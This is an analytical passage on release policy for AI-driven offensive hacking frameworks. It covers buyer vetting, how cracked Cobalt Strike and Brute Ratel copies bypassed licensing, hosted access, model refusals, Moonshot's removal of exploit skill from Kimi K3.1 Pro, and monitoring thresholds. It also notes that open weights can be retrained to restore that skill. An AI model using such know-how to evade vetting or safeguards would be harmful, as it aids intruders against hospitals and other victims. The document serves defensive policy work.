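Delaying a release helps only if defenders use the time. If a three-month warning led owners to fix a fifth of the systems that the framework could break into, the success rate in the worked estimate would fall from 3% to 2.4%, and yearly added harm would fall to $6.1 million. If they fixed nothing, the harm would just start three months later, when attackers may have better models. The PHP maintainers' early warning to large hosting companies probably helped prevent mass break-ins, but those companies had specific patches to install. A framework tries many different weaknesses, so a warning would be most useful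 to makers of detection software, who can learn to recognise the framework's activity.

A developer who wants to leave out the most dangerous parts of a framework should identify them by removing one part at a time, running each version with the same model, and comparing the results with those of a free coding agent. The most dangerous parts may not be the ready-made attack tools, because in the earlier tests on a simulated network, a better search method helped more than specialised tools did. Leaving a part out will inconvenience researchers more than attackers if a coding agent can rewrite it in an afternoon.

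### What vetting stops

MDSec, a British security company, has sold the command framework Nighthawk since 2021 and describes its unusually strict vetting of buyers in *Nighthawk*. Britain controls the framework's export, and MDSec sells it only in the European Union and a few other rich countries. The company checks who owns each buyer and how the buyer plans to use the tool. It requires customers to buy at least three licences, which rules out individuals, and lets them try the product only on MDSec's own machines. Every copy contains hidden marks that identify the buyer. When MDSec described these rules, it had seen no abuse of Nighthawk.

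The same rules stop one-person testing firms and almost everyone in Africa and Latin America from buying Nighthawk. This includes defenders in the places where attackers have used CyberStrikeAI against educational organisations.

Brute Ratel, a competing product, shows how vetting can fail. SANS, a security training organisation, cites reports that attackers set up sham American companies to get licences. The developer could revoke those licences, but then someone released a cracked version that works without a licence.

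An estimate for vetted access should therefore include the chance of a leak. In the worked estimate, each attacker causes $30,000 of added harm a year. Suppose vetting leaves 200 users, 4 of them malicious. Those 4 cause $120,000 of added harm. A 30% chance that a cracked copy gets out and brings in 100 more attackers for a year adds an expected $900,000. The total is about $1 million, most of it from the possible leak, compared with $7.7 million for open release.

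### Cobalt Strike and its cracked copies

Strategic Cyber, the company that first sold Cobalt Strike, screened every sale and trial request. It also weakened the trial version and put identifiers in the licensed one. One trial request seemed to come from a detective in a small-town police department. The company refused because it couldn't see why such a department would need the product. It later noticed that the sender's email name belonged to an office copier, concluded that someone had hacked the department, and called to warn it.

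Fortra, which bought the product in 2020, assesses the risk of every order and makes certain customers sign a statement about how they will use it. But criminals bypassed this screening by using stolen older versions and removing the licence checks. In 2021, attackers with a cracked copy took over more than 80% of the Irish health service's computer system. Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* says that attackers used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

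On 31 March 2023, an American court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security information among health organisations, to act against the servers behind the cracked copies. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), the order let them notify internet providers and national response teams, which helped take the servers offline. The case included copyright claims over Microsoft's and Fortra's code. Microsoft linked ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on health organisations in over 19 countries, and expected the criminals to try again.

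Police joined in on a larger scale in June 2024. Britain's National Crime Agency led an operation with forces from six other countries against 690 instances of malicious Cobalt Strike software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of the instances (86%) were offline.

In March 2025, Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. It also said the partners had seized more than 200 domains and were now taking servers down, on average, less than two weeks after detecting them. Fortra did not publish its starting number or say how it looked for copies, and it has a commercial interest in showing that criminals no longer favour its product. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* includes supportive comments from Fortra and Microsoft, but no outside measurement.

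Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, provides separate evidence. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the share of its investigations in which it found Beacon, the part of Cobalt Strike that runs on a victim's computer. The final column below shows what that share would have been if it had kept falling at the same rate as between 2021 and 2022.

| Year | Investigations with Beacon | At the 2021–22 rate of decline |
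|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | |
| 2021 | 28% | |
| 2022 | 15% | |
| 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| 2024 | 5% | 4% |
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |

Mandiant's figures support Fortra's claim that criminal use fell a lot, but they are not good evidence that the crackdown caused the fall. The share had almost halved before the court order, and it kept falling at about the same rate afterwards. One year is a weak basis for a trend, and the decline might have stopped without the crackdown. But defenders were already getting better at spotting Cobalt Strike, which gave attackers a separate reason to stop using it.

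Recorded Future (2025) still ranked Cobalt Strike first by server count, but such counts are inconclusive because they include servers with licensed copies.

The crackdown on Cobalt Strike probably prevented less harm than the drop in cracked copies suggests. In 2025, Mandiant found the AdaptixC2 backdoor in 5% of its ransomware investigations, and some of the attackers using it would presumably have chosen Cobalt Strike a few years earlier.

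Vetting probably delayed criminal use and kept some buyers out. It also made cracked copies easier to recognise. Dark Reading reports that these copies usually can't be updated, so Google's researchers worked out how to detect them by version without blocking paying customers. Defenders can't do the same with a free framework, because attackers and honest testers can both install the latest version.

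### Hosting the framework, or keeping it private

A company that sells downloadable software usually can't see how customers use it. Fortra's *License Authorization Files* states that Cobalt Strike does not report back to the company beyond its update process. A developer that runs the framework as a hosted service can log every action and close the account of anyone who attacks a target without permission. The developer can also make users prove that they control a target before the agent starts, for example by placing a code on the website they want to test. A user could delete this check from a downloaded program.

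If closing accounts cut the average number of attempts per attacker from 50 to 5, yearly added harm in the worked estimate would fall from $7.7 million to about $770,000. The service would also know how many users it has in total, a figure missing from nearly every misuse rate. Logging doesn't guarantee quick action, though. The person who broke into nine Mexican agencies was using a hosted model, and criminals can also steal honest customers' accounts.

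Testers have good reasons to dislike this arrangement. Information about their clients' weaknesses would pass through another company's computers, which would become an attractive target for attackers. Testers also couldn't test networks without an internet connection.

Keeping the framework private limits its use to the developer's own staff, unless somebody steals it. It doesn't stop attackers from using other frameworks or building their own, and it denies defenders all the benefit of a release. The developer can still publish test results, but other researchers will have trouble checking them without the code.

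### The model as a second point of control

An attacker needs both a framework and a model that can do the work and won't refuse it. The model's supplier can refuse requests, close accounts and decide what the model learns. Restricting a framework does little if attackers can use a free coding agent instead. The supplier's refusals also do little if the framework works just as well with another model. Attackers using ARTEX mostly chose models without visible safeguards.

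Refusals are a particularly weak barrier in open-weight models. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, and its British counterpart, AISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. For the next version, Moonshot tried to remove some of the model's ability to carry out such operations.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in early November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become better at exploiting vulnerabilities with more training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from practice tasks. The company removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

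The company then tested versions trained with and without this material on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choice, with the usual protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

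| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the material left in | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves nine tasks for every ten the other version solves. The effect is larger for an attack that needs three such exploits in a row. If each exploit succeeds independently, the attack's chance of success drops from 74% to 53%. Even so, anyone can now download a model more than twice as good at this test as its predecessor. Skilled users could also train the missing material back in, since open weights can be modified.

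Moonshot said that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The scores fit the narrower aim of not extending the frontier among open models. Kimi would have beaten DeepSeek's open model with the removed material, but scores slightly below it without that material. The removal may therefore have prevented some added harm, even though Kimi is still very capable. Moonshot's aim is also relative to other models, so it permits more dangerous releases as competitors' models improve.

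Moonshot chose this limit itself, but governments may impose others. Baptista reports that a week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. Such rules could affect Chinese developers of offensive frameworks too.

### The case for openness and the case against

The best argument for publishing a framework is that many defenders can't get a good test any other way. Schools and small hospitals may be unable to pay a penetration tester, and strict vetting excludes the small firms they might be able to afford. Moonshot makes a similar argument about old software that rarely gets a security review. Thousands of organisations need to test themselves, while an attacker needs only one working framework.

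Public code also helps defenders detect attacks. ReversingLabs used shared code to sort ARTEX forks into families, and Intezer used it to find hidden North Korean tools. If attackers had used only private code, both companies would have had less to compare.

Supporters can add that many attackers don't wait for anyone to publish. In the first half of 2025, attackers exploited 161 newly disclosed vulnerabilities, only 42% of which had a public proof of concept, according to Recorded Future's *H1 2025 Malware and Vulnerability Trends*. For the other 58%, they apparently had private exploits. The system that Google found in November 2026 shows that some attackers can also build their own agents. This argument is strong for skilled attackers but hardly applies to people who couldn't have built anything themselves.

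The main objection to publishing the code openly is that the developer can't restrict it afterwards. A developer who starts with vetted users can still publish the code six months later, and keeping that choice open has value when the estimate is as uncertain as this one.

Attackers also benefit from a new tool faster than defenders do. A free framework can help both sides find the same weakness, but defenders then have to fix it on every machine. Storm-0940 sometimes had administrator-level access within three hours, while an organisation may take weeks to test and install a patch. WannaCry was still spreading more than a year after the relevant patch came out.

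Defenders cannot always patch in time anyway. In 2018, attackers first exploited a vulnerability an average of 63 days after its patch came out. By 2025, the average was an estimated seven days before the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Both sides can use this figure, because it means that defenders have less time to respond but also that many attackers found those flaws without help from published code.

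The case for openness is strongest for tools that add little to what attackers already have, including most coding agents and libraries. For a complete offensive framework that clearly outperforms a free coding agent running the same model, the fact that a public release can't be undone seems more important than the case for openness. Developers should first offer such a framework only to vetted users or as a hosted service, with free access for small teams and users in poorer countries, so that the restrictions don't exclude the people openness would help most.

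### Signals and thresholds

Monitoring has to start before release, because a developer needs to know what normal use looks like.

| Signal | Source | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed intrusions | victims, police, security companies | reports arrive months late |
| Installations visible online | weekly internet scans | testers and attackers look alike |
| Renamed or altered copies | code-sharing sites, malware collections | searches by name miss them |
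| Account closures that involve the framework | model suppliers | misses open-weight models on private hardware |
| Score on a fixed test network | the developer, with each major new model | nobody is defending the network |

Scans should look for features of the code, because some ARTEX forks have new names and innocent-looking page titles, as YAC News notes. They should count separate networks as well as addresses. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* traces a brief jump in Cobalt Strike servers in December 2025 to address blocks that a single new organisation had recently acquired. A developer who watched only the total might have mistaken the jump for many new users.

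Before release, the developer should write down what it will do at each threshold. Afterwards it will have users to please and perhaps income to protect, and it will be tempted to explain away each bad case.

The harm estimate can help to set these thresholds. For an open release, its middle values imply 384 successful attacks in the first year. If investigators recognise the framework in 1% of them and report it promptly, about one confirmed case should appear every three months. The chance of three or more cases in three months is then only 8% if the estimate is right, but 76% if the true number of attacks is four times higher. Three cases in three months is therefore a reasonable signal to redo the estimate and hold back new features. Several victims of the same campaign should count as one case, because the calculation assumes that cases are independent.

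Some events, such as an attack on a hospital or deliberate destruction, need a response after a single case. So does a large jump on the test network when a new open-weight model comes out. That jump is especially useful because the developer can see it before attackers have had much time to use the model, whereas reports of intrusions describe what happened months ago.

### Whom to notify

The developer should arrange contacts in advance at the national cybersecurity agency, several makers of detection software and the main model suppliers. After a confirmed attack, it should notify the victim first, if it knows who that is, then the agency and the police. It should also tell the model supplier, which may be able to close the attacker's account, and the company hosting the attacker's server, which can take it offline. It should report copies with backdoors to code-sharing sites.

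Someone also has to answer outsiders' questions about how the tool is being used. MDSec complained that the security company Proofpoint published details of a Nighthawk campaign without asking whether it was legitimate, when it was a customer's authorised test. MDSec offers to confirm such cases without naming the customer. Strategic Cyber refused informal requests from private companies and released records only through a valid legal process. That protects customers better, but a defender who finds the tool on a hospital's network needs a quick answer. The developer of a new framework could confirm authorised tests as MDSec does, and require a legal process for all other requests.

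### What withdrawal can still do

Once forks exist, withdrawing a framework mainly stops attackers from getting the original developer's future improvements, though it also keeps some newcomers from finding a copy. The effect may be small if others take over development. YAC News found one ARTEX fork that advertises continued maintenance and another that translates it into English, so the framework has become easier for some people to use since its withdrawal.

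Withdrawal can also push honest users towards tampered copies. GitHub shows the same "not found" page for deleted and private projects, so visitors may not learn why a project disappeared. It is better to leave a page that explains the withdrawal, warns about copies and gives defenders a way to recognise the last genuine version. The developer can also keep helping to write detection rules, which work on forks that still share enough of the original code.

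### Two releases compared

Suppose one developer is about to release a general-purpose coding agent, and another is about to release an offensive agent framework like the one in the worked estimate. The coding agent will have 1 million users, 100 of them malicious. These attackers could easily switch to another free agent, so only 2% of the damage they do with the coding agent is added harm, compared with 20% for the offensive framework. If the other inputs are the same as in the worked estimate, each attacker using the coding agent adds $3,000 of harm a year, for a total of $300,000 a year.

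| | Coding agent | Offensive agent framework |
|---|---|---|
| First release | open, with approval prompts on by default | vetted users, trials on the developer's machines |
| Yearly added harm, middle values | $300,000 | about $1 million, or $7.7 million if open |
| Signal that matters most | hacking score compared with other free agents | a confirmed intrusion or a cracked copy |
| Threshold for action | a clear lead over those agents on the same model | one case |
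| First response | redo the estimate, hold back the feature responsible | revoke the licence, send out detection rules, notify the agency |
| Value of withdrawal | very low | high before a leak, low afterwards |

Vetting a million people to prevent $300,000 of harm would make little sense. But that figure assumes an added share of 2%, so the developer should keep comparing the agent with its competitors. If a new feature made the agent much better at hacking and the added share rose to 20%, the harm would rise to $3 million even with the same number of attackers. Add-ons for security testing need their own estimate and possibly their own vetting.

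While access to the offensive framework is limited, one confirmed attack is enough to justify action. The 4 expected attackers would together succeed about 6 times a year, and if investigators recognise 1% of these attacks, there is only a 6% chance that they will recognise even one in a given year. A confirmed case would suggest that the vetting has failed or that a copy has leaked.

After six months, the developer can decide whether to publish the code. Publishing would be worthwhile only if the benefit to defenders exceeded the extra harm, which is $6.7 million a year at the middle values and considerably more on average. If free coding agents have caught up by then, publishing will add less harm but also help defenders less, because attackers and defenders can both use those agents instead. If a cracked copy is already circulating, keeping the code from honest users protects fewer people,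 and the developer may do more good by publishing it along with the detection rules.
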